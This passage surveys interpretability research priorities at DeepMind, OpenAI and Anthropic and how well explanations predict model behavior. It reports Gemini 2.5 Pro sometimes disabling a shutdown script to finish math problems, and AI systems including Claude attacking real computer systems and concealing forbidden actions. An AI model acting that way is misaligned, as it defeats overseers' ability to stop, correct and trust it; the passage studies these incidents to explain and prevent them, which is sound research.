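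The DeepMind team wants researchers to validate their understanding with a falsifiable prediction about more than their own technical concepts. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. If so, stating in the prompt that shutdown takes priority should end the behavior, and in the team's tests it did. This explanation covered one behavior and did not involve a circuit.

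Some of the team's own work did poorly by the same standard. The team had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoders to hold up better on out-of-distribution inputs because people could interpret them. This expectation was mostly wrong, and the team cut back its research on the method. The autoencoders' scores for accurately reproducing a model's activity had improved without revealing the problem.

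*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a researcher at OpenAI, replies that people who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. Progress may also be faster than the name circuit suggests. Each attention head in that circuit has 64 channels, but by training new models with very few connections, OpenAI's researchers found circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. These circuits also passed a slightly harder test, in which the rest of the network was set to its average over all kinds of training text instead of over the task's own sentences. Researchers have yet to show that the approach works for models that weren't trained this way.

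A commenter on that essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could change the answer. The bone's effect on the choice of name is a small example, since it came through heads that nobody had included in the circuit. But a forecast can be useful without being certain.

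Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a complete account of how networks work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team, too, has changed its priorities and now favors research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading what the models write. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and people want to know why.

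Such investigations explain particular actions, so they don't need a theory of everything the model might do. They must still identify the right cause, and removing it should prevent the action when the model faces the same situation again. Karvonen and colleagues tested claims of almost exactly this form, and access to a model's activations did not help the forecaster judge which were true. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's behavior. Such predictions are general claims about models that don't exist yet, and explaining past incidents won't be enough to support them.
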